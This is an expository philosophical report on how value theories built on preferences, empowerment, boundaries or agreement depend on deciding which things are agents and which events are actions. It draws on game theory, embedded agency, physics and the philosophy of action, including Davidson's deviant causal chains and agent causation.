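# Telling agents from non-agents and actions from events when value is defined by agency

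## What does it mean to define value by what agents want or do?

An agency-based definition of value defines what is good in terms of agents' preferences, their power to act, the boundaries around them, or what they would agree on. Moral philosophers, welfare economists and artificial intelligence theorists have all proposed such definitions. They are appealing because their proponents do not have to draw up a list of good things (pleasure, knowledge, beauty) and defend it against people with a different list. Instead, facts about the agents determine what is good. However, the definition is incomplete until someone has settled which things in the world are agents.

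In this report, an *event* is anything that happens, whether or not anyone does it, such as a tile sliding off a roof in the wind. An *action* is an event, or the bringing about of one, that we attribute to an agent as something it did, such as a roofer throwing the tile down. The tile may fall along the same path in both cases. An *agent* is something that acts and has goals or preferences, though what else agency requires is disputed. A *preference* ranks one outcome above another. For example, the roofer would rather see the tile in the skip than on the pavement. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that X gets a higher number than Y exactly when the agent prefers X to Y. An outcome can be as small as a meal or as large as a *history*, the complete course of a world from its first state onwards.

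### Preferences, powers, boundaries, agreements

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-developed version of the idea that the good consists in satisfying preferences. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, starts from the difference between a moral judgement about a society and a selfish one. A millionaire who praises capitalism because it made him rich is only reporting his own interest. He would be judging morally if he chose between capitalism and socialism as though he had the same chance of landing in any social position under either. Let there be n positions, and let Uⱼ be the utility of whoever occupies position j. A rational chooser in this situation maximises expected utility, which is

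W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

or the average of everyone's utility. As long as the size of the population stays fixed, maximising the average and maximising the sum come to the same thing.

Averaging requires numbers that measure how strongly people want things, not just the order in which they rank them. Harsanyi gets these numbers from what people will risk for the things they want. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000 must value the win at least a thousand times as much as he minds losing the $5, although the prize is only 200 times the stake.

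Harsanyi also reaches the sum by a second route, from axioms. Suppose that every individual's preferences, and those of the person making the moral judgement, satisfy the usual rationality conditions for choice under risk. Suppose also that whenever at least one individual prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, the judge morally prefers A. Then the judge's ranking must have the form

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

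with every weight above zero. Making the weights equal takes a further axiom, that the judge treat different individuals alike. Both derivations begin with the n individuals already in place. Equal treatment is therefore a strong guarantee for anything on the list and no help in drawing the list up: whatever gets on it counts as much as everyone else, and whatever stays off counts for nothing.

A different tradition looks at what agents are able to do and leaves open what they want. Its best-known measure is *empowerment*, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate it with a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle waiting, because owning it keeps an option open. Formally, let A be the agent's action and S what its sensors register afterwards. Empowerment is

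E = max I(A; S)

where I(A; S) is the information, in bits, that the action and the later sensor reading carry about each other, and the maximum ranges over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. In a world without chance this reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of sensor states that the agent can reach. One of the earliest examples was a maze of ten squares by ten. The agent has five options at each step (four directions and staying put) and looks five steps ahead. Its empowerment runs from 3.46 bits in the worst square to 5.52 in the best, which works out at 11 and 46 reachable squares. An agent whose actions change nothing it can sense has zero bits.

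Salge and colleagues treat empowerment as a motive for the agent's own behaviour. It becomes a definition of value for others once a second party is supposed to keep it high, and it then matters that the formula leaves out goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, model a robot that assists a human without knowing which of N goals she holds. They prove that a robot maximising her empowerment can choose an interface that gives her enormous influence over things irrelevant to every one of those goals, rather than one through which she could attain them all. An alternative measure by Heitzig and Potham avoids this by estimating, for each candidate goal, how probable it is that the human would reach it if she pursued it, and then aggregating the results. But this measure needs a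 list of candidate goals, and the model takes that list as given, along with the human and the set of actions open to her.

Defining value by boundaries requires less knowledge of what anyone wants. A boundary divides what belongs to an agent from what belongs to its environment, and on this view the good is that nobody crosses it without the agent's permission. A surgeon may cut as deep as a mugger, but the patient has consented to the surgeon's cut. One can respect a stranger's boundary while knowing very little about the stranger's tastes, provided one knows where the boundary lies. That is easy to tell for skin but harder for a reputation or a shared house.

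Value can also be defined by what agents would agree to. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that just principles are those people would choose in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides from each of them which place in society they will occupy. Harsanyi's set-up is nearly the same, but it leads to a different verdict. Suppose one society has three social positions with utilities of 10, 8 and 3, and another has three with 5, 5 and 4. Harsanyi's chooser takes the first society because its average utility is higher, at 7 against about 4.7. Rawls has the parties choose by the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst position. Applied to utilities, that rule favours the second society, where the worst-off person has 4 instead of 3. Harsanyi thinks maximin is highly irrational. What agents "would agree on" therefore depends on how the theorist has them reason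 and on who is included. The question of whom to include is harder when the parties may be very unlike one another, as in the AI researcher Andrew Critch's account of shared norms.

### A game comes with its players

All this borrows from game theory, where the agents are given at the outset. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players, a set of at least two strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player. The standard example there is the stag hunt, in which two hunters have lost sight of each other and each must decide whether to keep after the stag, which takes both of them to catch, or settle for a hare.

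| | Col hunts stag | Col hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell lists Row's payoff first. The table gives two players, two moves for each, and how each player values every outcome. A move is what game theory treats as an action, which is one option from a given set. The theorist specified all of this before the analysis began.

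Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), in *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, explicitly split a game into an arena, which models its dynamics, and players, who intervene in the arena by making decisions. The arena includes a function that takes the state of play and the players' strategies as separate inputs and returns what happens next.

A description of a physical world has no such slots. The simplest picture of one is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells whose states a fixed rule updates step by step. The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Every cell on its infinite square grid is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and a dead cell with exactly three comes alive. Every other cell is dead at the next step. The rule determines the next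 state of the grid from the present state alone, so the game has no players.

Some patterns in the Game of Life can look like agents to an onlooker. Three live cells in a row flip back and forth between a horizontal and a vertical bar. A group of five, the "glider", seems to crawl diagonally across the grid, although *The Existence of Software* points out that the cells stay put and the moving object exists at a higher level of description. Gliders may still be real, since Runestone Academy's *Realism* notes that hurricanes are only patterns of air flow and get personal names, and that people do not keep the same cells over time either. If being a pattern in changing material ruled out agency, people would not be agents.

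Suppose a glider runs into a stationary block of four live cells, and some steps later the block is gone. The rule determines the state of every cell at every step, but it doesn't settle whether the glider destroyed the block or merely took part in a process that ended without one, or whether the block's disappearance was bad for anybody. Before an agency-based definition can be applied here, someone has to specify which things are agents, which events are their actions, what the agents prefer, and how much each agent counts. Not every definition depends equally on all four. Empowerment doesn't require preferences, but it is undefined without a set of actions. Harsanyi's formula doesn't mention actions, but he estimates utilities from the gambles people accept, and accepting a gamble is an action.

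### Which structures, which preferences, in what units

The pseudonymous essayist niplav (2023) names two of these difficulties. The *identification problem* is to say what kinds of physical structure have preferences, and the *location problem* is to say where exactly in the world those preferences are. Intuition about what counts as an agent doesn't solve the identification problem, niplav argues, because evolution also seems agent-like, yet hardly anyone accepts a duty to spend a significant share of our resources on copying and storing DNA. The location problem remains even if only humans count, because someone would still have to determine which of the computations in a human brain is the preference.

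How much each agent counts is partly a moral question and partly a question of units. As Harsanyi (2008) puts it in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, we cannot add different people's utilities unless they are all in the same units, and game theory doesn't supply common units, since it never compares one player's payoffs with another's. If we multiply all of Row's payoffs in the stag hunt by a hundred, the game stays the same, but the sum of the payoffs now depends almost entirely on what Row wants.

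Harsanyi's remedy is imaginative empathy. The judge imagines having the other person's position, tastes, education and psychological make-up, and asks how much satisfaction a given outcome would then bring. This relies on what he calls the similarity postulate, which holds that people's basic psychological reactions are much the same once we allow for such differences. He admits that no observation can test the postulate directly. But he argues that we already rely on it when we take other people to be conscious and not mindless robots, so it would be illogical to reject it when judging their satisfaction.

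That seems a fair reply when the agents are human. But it is hard to apply to an ant colony or a business firm, and impossible to apply to a glider, because the judge doesn't know what to imagine. A definition meant to cover any agent a world may contain needs another source of weights, such as the formula Caspar Oesterheld has proposed for preference utilitarianism in physical worlds.

### Agents inside the world they act on

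Empowerment can't be computed without a clear interface between agent and world, as Salge and colleagues acknowledge. The glider lacks one, but real agents might supply it, with eyes and ears for inputs and hands for outputs. An example from Salge and colleagues shows that empowerment also depends on where the interface is drawn. An agent walks about a grid with a box in the middle that it can push. If its sensors register only its own position, its empowerment is the same in every square. If they also register the box's position, its empowerment is higher near the box, though its actions bring about no more states of the world than before. If it also senses every action it has taken, the differences vanish again, because every sequence of actions now leads to a distinct reading everywhere. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a property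 of the interface between agent and environment. In a simulation, the programmer has already decided what that interface is.

Outside simulations, no agent is separate from its environment and connected to it only by input and output channels. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain how such an agent differs from a real one. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him it is a function from button presses to pixels. Textbook agents are like Alexei. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, is also outside its environment: at each step the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent chooses each action based on all the previous exchanges.

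Emmy acts in the real world, and her environment contains her, so which action she takes is a fact about that environment. Since she takes only one action, it is unclear what it means for her to choose an action that is better than the rest. The physical world also has no marked point where Emmy's inputs arrive. Light falls on her retina, a signal runs along the optic nerve, and cells in her cortex respond. A theorist could call any of these events the input. Likewise, the output could be the decision, the nerve impulse, the finger pressing the switch, or the lamp coming on.

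Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy *embedded*. Such agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of parts similar to those of everything around them. These features are connected. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain a second copy of it, and then any input and output channels one had defined for the agent no longer hold. Suppose two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, and Emmy is the program in one of them. Demski and Garrabrant observe that whether Emmy controls one robot's behaviour or both depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself". A payoff table would list the robots as two players, Row and Col, each with its own moves, but the wiring of the two machines is equally compatible with a table that has a single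 player.

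## What goes wrong if everything is an agent and every event an action?

If good is defined as the satisfaction of preferences, counting everything as an agent can make any course of events good. A theorist might still count everything to avoid deciding which patterns in Conway's Game of Life are agents. This leaves nobody out and fits physics, whose laws make no exception for people. But every agent needs preferences, and for most things the only evidence of a preference is what the thing does. If we assume that each thing wants whatever it does, every preference is satisfied no matter what happens.

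### A utility function for any behaviour

The argument behind this is short. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, starts from a system's complete policy, which is a rule specifying what the system will do after any history of the world so far. Let h be such a history and a something the system might do next. Now define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy prescribes a after h, and 0 otherwise.

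A system that follows its policy scores 1 on U at every step, which is the highest possible score, so its behaviour maximises U. The argument depends only on what the system does, so it applies to a landslide as well as to a chess champion. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, and suggests that its utility function may be one that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does in each situation.

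Shah argues that the twitcher satisfies expected utility theory, so satisfying it can't be what makes a system goal-directed. Shah was responding to some people who had concluded from coherence arguments that a highly intelligent machine must pursue goals. Those arguments purport to show that anyone who departs from the theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation is certain to do better.

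Shah notes that the construction is older than his essay. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) has a version in which an agent is rewarded every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H, where H can be any non-empty set of histories. The agent's best policy then keeps to H with probability 1. The paper uses this to prove that a reward function for well-behaved AI exists, provided that good behaviour is possible, and calls the example trivial. Using sets of histories also closes a small gap in the step-by-step version. Suppose a robot's policy leads it to break down at noon, and one departure from the policy would keep it running until evening. In the step-by-step version, the robot would lose one point for the departure but could then collect a point at every step of the afternoon, so breaking down would not maximise its total. If H contains only what the robot actually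 does, the departure ends all further reward.

The axioms of rational choice do not rule out such utility functions. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, and where nothing is left to chance they require only that preferences be transitive, so anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z. Ranking the actual history first and all others equal second meets that requirement. Harsanyi could measure how much people want things by looking at the bets they accept, but this method cannot be used on a falling stone because it does not accept bets.

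Another way to block the construction is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a moment, and not on how the world got there. A planet then cannot prefer each point of its orbit to the one before, because after a full circle it would have to prefer its starting point to itself. But it can be indifferent between all the points, in which case going round is as good as anything else it might do. A stone that rolls into a valley and stays there can prefer valleys. The restriction rules out some strict preferences, but everything can still have a utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts his argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. That may well be right, but anyone who relies on the connection must say which utility functions express real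 goals, which mathematics alone doesn't settle.

### Three satisfied cells

The construction also works on a whole history at once. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any behaviour we observe is consistent with a utility function that rates the history in which it occurred above all others.

Suppose a world has three cells, A, B and C, and lasts for one step, after which each cell is either live or dead. There are eight possible histories. The rule leaves A and C live and B dead. We count each cell as an agent and its final state as its action, and we credit each cell with a utility of 1 for the state the rule produced and 0 for the other state. The value of a history is the sum of the three utilities.

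| Cells that end up as they actually did | Number of such histories | Score by what the actual cells want | Score by what each history's own cells want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the actual history) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The third column puts the actual history first. If the rule had killed all three cells, the history with three dead cells would have come first, with the same score of 3. The actual history also comes first under unequal weights, as long as they are all above zero, because every cell gets its full utility there and at least one cell gets nothing in any other history. Rawls's maximin rule gives the same verdict, because the worst-off cell has 1 in the actual history and 0 in all the others. Harsanyi and Rawls disagree about how to weigh conflicting interests, but the cells' interests don't conflict here.

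Judging the other seven histories by the wants of cells in this one may seem unfair, because if A had ended up dead, the same reasoning would have credited A with wanting to be dead. The last column therefore shows how each history scores by the wants of its own cells, and all eight tie at 3. Whatever happens is best under the first method and ties with every alternative under the second. Neither method lets us find fault with what happens, because that requires at least one agent to want something it doesn't get.

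If everything is an agent and every event an action, we might infer what each agent wants from what happens. Then when lightning splits a tree and the tree falls on a walker, the lightning wanted to strike, the tree wanted to fall, and the walker wanted to be crushed. But she did not want that, and we know it because she would have jumped aside if she had looked up. This is evidence about what she would have done in other circumstances. A theorist who admits it no longer infers wants only from what happened, and has to explain why such evidence counts for the walker but not for the tree.

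Suppose he makes the exception for her anyway and leaves the other two as they were. The actual history now scores 2, one point each for the lightning and the tree. A history with no strike scores 1, for the walker. Her survival is the better outcome only if she counts for more than the lightning and the tree together. She could on the essayist Brian Tomasik's graded view, in which everything counts but most things count for very little. That view could not help in the original three-cell world, because no cell there had a preference that a larger weight could protect.

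### Seven agents from three cells

If everything is an agent, a tree counts as many agents, because its branches and leaves are agents too. So are the groups that things form, and n cells form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups. Three cells, A, B and C, make seven candidates: each cell alone, the three pairs and the whole. Twenty cells make 1,048,575. The hundred squares of the ten-by-ten maze in which Salge and colleagues measured empowerment make about 1.3 × 10³⁰. "Everything" includes all of these groups, although nearly all of them are scattered collections that nobody would pick out for any purpose.

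The number of agents matters even when every preference is genuine. Three housemates are deciding whether to get a dog. Cora would gain 3 units of utility, and Ann and Ben would lose 1 each, so the sum is +1 in favour of the dog. Suppose groups also count as agents, and each group sides with the majority of its members and has a stake of 1. The pair of Ann and Ben would then lose 1, and so would the household as a whole. The two pairs that include Cora are split and have no preference. The sum is now −1, against the dog, although no housemate's preferences have changed.

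Most people would say that the household has no interests beyond those of Ann, Ben and Cora, so counting it means counting them twice. This is sensible, but it relies on a rule for leaving out overlapping candidates, and a theorist who counts everything as an agent has given up such rules. He also can't claim that the extra agents make no difference, since two of them reversed the verdict here. There is also no obvious place to stop when counting smaller agents, because Ann's body is made up of cells.

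### How game theory avoids the problem

Games often include events that no player brings about, such as the deal in poker, and game theorists don't attribute preferences to the cards. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), divided the moves of a game into personal moves, which a player chooses, and chance moves, which have fixed probabilities. Later writers often assign the chance moves to an extra player called Nature, which has fixed probabilities instead of a choice of strategies and receives no payoffs.

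In 1967, Harsanyi used this device in a new way, to analyze games with incomplete information. Two firms bidding for a contract, for example, may not know each other's costs, so neither knows exactly which game it is playing. Harsanyi added a chance move at the start, in which Nature draws a "type" for each firm, such as high-cost or low-cost, from a probability distribution that both firms know. Each firm sees only its own type, so it now knows which game it is playing but not which type Nature drew for the other firm.

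In a game against nature, which the mathematician John Milnor analysed in 1954, a single decision-maker faces an unknown state of the world and has no probabilities for it. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 4 in rain and 3 in dry weather, and leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 9 in dry weather. Laplace's rule treats rain and dry weather as equally likely, so it favours leaving the umbrella (4.5 against 3.5). Wald's maximin rule compares the worst outcomes, so it favours carrying it (3 against 0). Wald's rule would be a natural choice against an opponent who gained whatever the walker lost, but it seems rather pessimistic when applied to the weather. The four values are the same whether or not anyone is choosing the column, so the theorist has to know which is the case before drawing the table.

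The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same division to separate two disciplines. Decision theory treats all outcomes as exogenous "moves of nature", while game theory studies outcomes that depend on several deliberating agents, who try to work out how the others will reason. In each discipline, someone has sorted the moves from the mere events in advance. The distinction remains even when a theorist tries to bring the players inside the formal system. Capucci (2022), in *Diegetic representation of feedback in open games*, objects that in an earlier framework a player's thinking about what else he might have done takes place outside the system. Capucci starts with the dynamics of the game, derives an arena from them, and then adds the players. He finally surrounds everything with a context that contains the payoff function and Nature's move, so the players and Nature still enter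 at different stages.

Game theory provides methods for analysing a game once it has been specified, but not for deciding whether an event is a chance move or a personal move, meaning one made by a player. Suppose a card dealer gives the ace of spades to the player on the left. If the dealer is honest, the modeller treats this as a chance move with probability 1/52. If the dealer is cheating, the same event is a personal move, and the dealer is an additional player with his own payoffs.

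Treating Nature as an agent does no harm for most purposes in game theory. Suppose Nature gets a payoff of 1 for dealing exactly the cards it deals. The probabilities and the other players' payoffs stay the same, so nobody's best strategy changes. But if we add up everybody's payoffs to find out which outcome is best, Nature's 1 counts in favour of whatever cards were dealt. An agency-based definition of value can't treat the division between players and chance as a modelling convenience, because what it counts as valuable depends on that division.

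### When wind and electrons are agents

Physicists have good reasons for using the word "agent" broadly. In *Agency in Physics*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2020) observes that, in a wide sense, any physical system that affects another can be called an agent. A gas heats up when it is compressed, whether by a person pushing a piston or by wind driving a mass of air down a mountainside. Rovelli explains that an agent is a system whose own physics we leave out of the account. We start with the push and don't ask what caused it. A meteorite is an agent in this sense when we are studying the surface of the Moon.

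By convention, game theorists assign an event that their model doesn't explain to Nature, which has no interests. Rovelli instead assigns such an event to an agent.

The wide sense is one of several that Rovelli distinguishes. He says people commonly use the word more narrowly, for systems such as humans that make independent, intentional decisions. He separates external agents like the meteorite from internal agents, whose workings we could reconstruct (a computer that controls a door), and from independent agents, whose workings are too complex for us to reconstruct (a man deciding whether to open it). Random agents follow genuinely probabilistic laws. Supernatural agents would obey no physical laws, and he doesn't think they are worth considering.

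Even so, his physical model of choosing requires very little. A warm body occasionally touches a colder world made of N parts, which all have the same average energy before a contact. During the contact, some heat passes into one part and makes it warmer than the rest for a while. One of N possible futures has come about, which yields log₂ N bits of information, or 3 bits if there are eight parts. The rise in entropy as heat flows from warm to cold has to be large enough to offset this information, so a body at the same temperature as its surroundings can't choose. Rovelli counts the warm body as an example of agency. It works well for his purpose, which is to explain why agents affect the future and not the past, and where the information in a choice comes from. But the model shouldn't be used to decide who has interests, since the warm body has no reason to prefer one part to another.

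Rovelli likewise lets any physical system count as an observer. In relational quantum mechanics, his interpretation of quantum theory, a system's quantum state is always relative to an observer, meaning a second system that interacts with it. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, reply that a notion of agency broad enough to fit all such systems is too thin to be useful. They ask why we should distinguish agency from interaction if every interacting system is an agent. They add that calling these systems agents explains nothing about quantum mechanics that Rovelli's interpretation doesn't already explain without the term.

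They propose instead that an agent is an information-processing system that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. Sorting incoming data into categories is the minimum that counts as modelling. More complex agents have feedback between their models, and the most complex can draw on stored patterns and simulate situations that have never occurred. The definition excludes systems that lack suitable internal structure or never interact with anything. Storing information isn't enough, because an agent must also organise and use it.

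This seems to rule out a single cell in the Game of Life, since it has no parts to organise anything with. But Barzegar and colleagues think that four electrons can have enough structure to model their environment. They even allow that one electron could in principle qualify, if it sorts its interactions by position and spin and the result informs what it does next. They admit that this is counterintuitive, and consider either grading agents by the complexity of their models or raising the threshold for agency.

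Their account also openly makes agency depend on how we describe a thing. An atom can qualify as an agent when we regard it as a composition of particles, but not when we regard it as a single unit. Ants are agents, and in the appropriate context the anthill is too. A physicist can switch between such descriptions as the problem requires. But switching changes the number of terms in a sum of utilities, and in the housemates example two additional terms were enough to reverse the result.

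Physicists can use the word "agent" this broadly because little in their work depends on it. Rovelli points out that we can replace "if an agent acts on the system in this way" with "if the system happens to interact in this way" without losing any of the physics. We can't make that replacement in a definition of value based on agency. Barzegar and colleagues mention a river eroding its banks as an example of agency in the loosest sense. If the good is that nobody crosses an agent's boundary without permission, and the bank is an agent, we need to know whether the bank consents. If it consents to whatever happens to it, erosion violates nothing, and neither does anything else. If it never consents, every contact between two things is a violation. A definition based on agreement has a similar problem when each party ranks the actual history first, because then they all agree on whatever happens.

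Definitions based on power avoid the problem of the utility function that assigns 1 to whatever happens, because empowerment ignores preferences. But they face the counting problem. For example, a dam may leave the farmers downstream with more options and the river with fewer, and whether the total rises depends on whether the river counts as one agent, many, or none.

The minimalist account would probably not count the river as an agent, since eroding a bank doesn't require a model of it. But the account was not designed to show that agents have preferences. Barzegar and colleagues regard a rival proposal, which defines agency as control by means of preferences, as more demanding than their own. Their minimal agent satisfies a norm only in the sense that what it has registered informs what it does next. An electron could meet that condition without preferring anything. Including it in a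 sum of satisfied preferences would still require attributing preferences to it, and the only method that works for every system is to use a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the system does.

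## What makes an event something an agent does?

A woman raises her arm to hail a taxi. If a friend had lifted it while she was asleep, her arm might have followed the same path, but she would not have raised it. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left when we subtract the arm's going up from someone's raising it. A theorist who could answer this question would no longer have to say that lightning and falling trees act, or infer wants from what they do.

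Three more events help test the answers philosophers have given. The woman steps into the sun and her pupils narrow by reflex. A spider walks across a table. Acid dissolves a lump of zinc.

### Reasons that cause

The most widely accepted answer comes from Donald Davidson, who argues in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) that acting for a reason involves the same notion of cause that we use to explain events outside psychology. An agent's *primary reason* for an action is a desire for some end and a belief that the action will achieve it. The woman wants a taxi and believes that raising her arm will get her one.

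Having a suitable reason for an action isn't enough to make it the reason someone acted, because people often have several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but Larry went for the haircut. On Davidson's account, the haircut was his reason because only that desire and belief caused him to go.

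People also do things they don't intend. Suppose a man flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar he didn't know was there. For Davidson this is a single event, a movement of the man's hand, with three descriptions. It counts as an action because it is intentional under at least one of them, so the man did alert the burglar, though not intentionally.

This is useful to anyone defining value by preferences, because it allows an agent's own action to turn out badly for him. On Davidson's account the man wanted light and had no desire to warn a burglar. Davidson also allows for weakness of will: the causally strongest reason need not be the one the agent considers best, so people can act intentionally against their own judgement. Even an intentional action is therefore imperfect evidence of what its agent thinks best.

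The woman's raising of her arm passes Davidson's test. The narrowing of her pupils fails because no belief or desire of hers causes it, and the acid fails because it has no beliefs or desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* attributes to Davidson the view that only creatures with language have such attitudes. If he was right, the spider fails too, and presumably so do babies. Other philosophers attribute beliefs and desires to animals whenever this best explains their behaviour, and they could keep the rest of Davidson's theory.

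### The nervous climber

Davidson himself described a case that poses a serious problem for the theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hand opens. They gave him a reason to let go and they caused his hand to open, but he didn't let go intentionally, and the opening of his hand wasn't something he did.

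Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. It shows that the reasons must cause the movement in the right way. It is hard to specify that way without saying that the agent controls the movement, and an agent's control is what the theory was supposed to explain.

The causal chain can also deviate after a genuine action. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally but didn't intentionally kill his enemy. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser require that the outcome follow the agent's plan, and the man's plan didn't include a stampede. That requirement seems about right, but it doesn't help with the climber, who performed no action for a plan to cover.

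To deal with the climber case, Mele proposed that forming the intention must be the proximate cause of the movement, with nothing in between. But nerve signals come between intention and movement whenever anyone does anything, so Mele's condition needs a further explanation of why an attack of nerves counts as an interruption and a nerve signal doesn't. Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith instead require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who let go on purpose would have opened his hand differently if the rope had been stickier, and might have changed his mind on noticing a safety latch. The nervous climber's hand would have opened in the same way regardless. Some recent writers add findings about attention and motor control to explain what the nervous climber lacks.

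According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers haven't agreed on any solution. Davidson stopped looking for one. In his introduction he says that his request for an analysis of agency "goes unanswered", and that a later essay contradicts his optimistic footnote about finding sufficient conditions for intentional action. *On deviant causal chains* argues that no general criterion is needed. That may well be true for people, since we usually recognise a deviant case when we see one. But that view is little use to someone who has to find the agents in an unfamiliar world, where intuitions about nervousness don't apply.

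### Guiding a movement while it happens

Harry Frankfurt (1978) looked for the mark of action in what the agent is doing while the movement takes place, and thought Davidson and his followers were wrong to look for it in what comes before. If someone hangs a bag on the woman's wrist as her arm goes up, she will push harder or use the other arm. She is guiding the movement, which includes being ready to compensate when something interferes. The climber isn't guiding his hand as it opens, so letting go is something that happens to him.

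Guidance doesn't require reasoning, so animals can act. A spider walking across a table directly controls its legs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, but it doesn't control them when a draught blows it off the edge. Frankfurt argued that raising an arm differs from having it lifted in the same way. An explanation of the difference therefore shouldn't rely on abilities that spiders lack. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raises the question of whether we can be sure that spiders lack intentions, and refers to research on spider cognition. If spiders do have intentions, a theory based on intentions could include them too, and Frankfurt's argument would be much weaker.

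The reflex is a harder test for Frankfurt's condition. The woman's pupils narrow in the sun, widen again in the shade and keep adjusting as the light changes. Something guides them, but we would say it is a mechanism in her and not the woman herself. Frankfurt's condition excludes the reflex only because it requires guidance *by the agent*. To apply it, we must already be able to tell what she does from what a part of her does.

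### The agent as a cause

Some philosophers think that any account built out of states and events inside a person leaves out the person. Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, makes this objection to the theory that beliefs and desires cause actions. She accepts for the sake of argument that actions are events, but denies that saying which events are actions is enough to describe human agency.

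Hornsby's examples are people who intentionally do something by not moving. One woman decides that she shouldn't have a chocolate and doesn't reach for the box. Another lets the telephone ring because she doesn't want to be disturbed. Each has a reason for what she does, but there is no event that is her doing it. Hornsby also imagines someone who spoils a show to take revenge on its producer. She might put a sleeping tablet in the principal performer's drink, or she might simply fail to turn up, and the same desire would explain either. If she fails to turn up, a game theorist could still count "stay at home" as her move, but none of the physical events of that evening would be her action.

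Roderick Chisholm proposed in 1964 that the agent, a lasting thing rather than an event or state, causes the action. He called this *immanent* causation, and the causing of one event by another *transeunt* causation. When a man raises his arm, he causes an event in his brain by immanent causation, and that event makes the arm go up by transeunt causation. Inanimate objects have only transeunt causation. Helen Steward (2012) explains agency through *two-way powers*, which an agent can either exercise or not, and she credits many animals with them. An acid has no such power, since it can't refrain from reacting with zinc.

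The usual objection, which C. D. Broad made in 1952, is that this doesn't explain why the action starts when it does. Suppose the woman is forty years old and raises her arm at 9.14. If a taxi came round the corner just before, that event helps to explain why her arm went up then. But the woman was also there at 9.13, and for forty years before that, so citing her as the cause doesn't explain the timing. A defender of agent causation could add that she had just seen the taxi, but then her seeing it appears to be the whole explanation. Davidson argued that calling the agent the cause explains nothing. Randolph Clarke raised the further worry that a thing has its causal powers because of its properties, in which case causation by things may turn out to be causation by events.

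A defender can reply that every explanation stops somewhere, and that causation between events is no less mysterious. That may be true, but a theorist looking at a Game of Life grid still wouldn't know what to look for, because "an agent started this" doesn't describe any feature of the grid.

Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard hold that we can understand agency only from the practical standpoint of someone deciding what to do. If they are right, no description of the world from outside would identify the actions in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers find this view unsatisfactory because it does not show how anyone can control anything in a world where events explain all movements.

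### Actions as causings

Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, keep the idea that agents are causes but reject Chisholm's claim that agents cause their actions. Suppose that an action is an event that an agent causes. If her causing of that event is also an action, she must cause the causing as well, and then the causing of the causing, so raising an arm takes infinitely many actions. If her causing of the event isn't an action, we need a principle for deciding which causings are actions. Counting only intentional causings as actions doesn't stop the regress, because if an event is an intentional action, the agent must have caused it intentionally, which makes her causing of it an action too.

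They propose that an action is an agent's causing of an event, and that the causing isn't itself an event. It can't be the event that the agent causes, just as making a pot isn't the pot. They argue that it also isn't an earlier event that makes, say, a person's arm rise. Such an event would presumably be in the nervous system, where we couldn't see it without special apparatus, but we see people raise their arms all the time.

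The word "movement" hides the difference because it can mean either her moving her arm or her arm's moving. Alvarez and Hyman call the event that the agent causes the *result* of her action, and they call the effects of that event *consequences*. The arm's rising is the result of raising it, and the taxi's stopping is a consequence. They think Chisholm confused an action with its result by treating the arm's rising, which the brain event causes, as the man's raising his arm.

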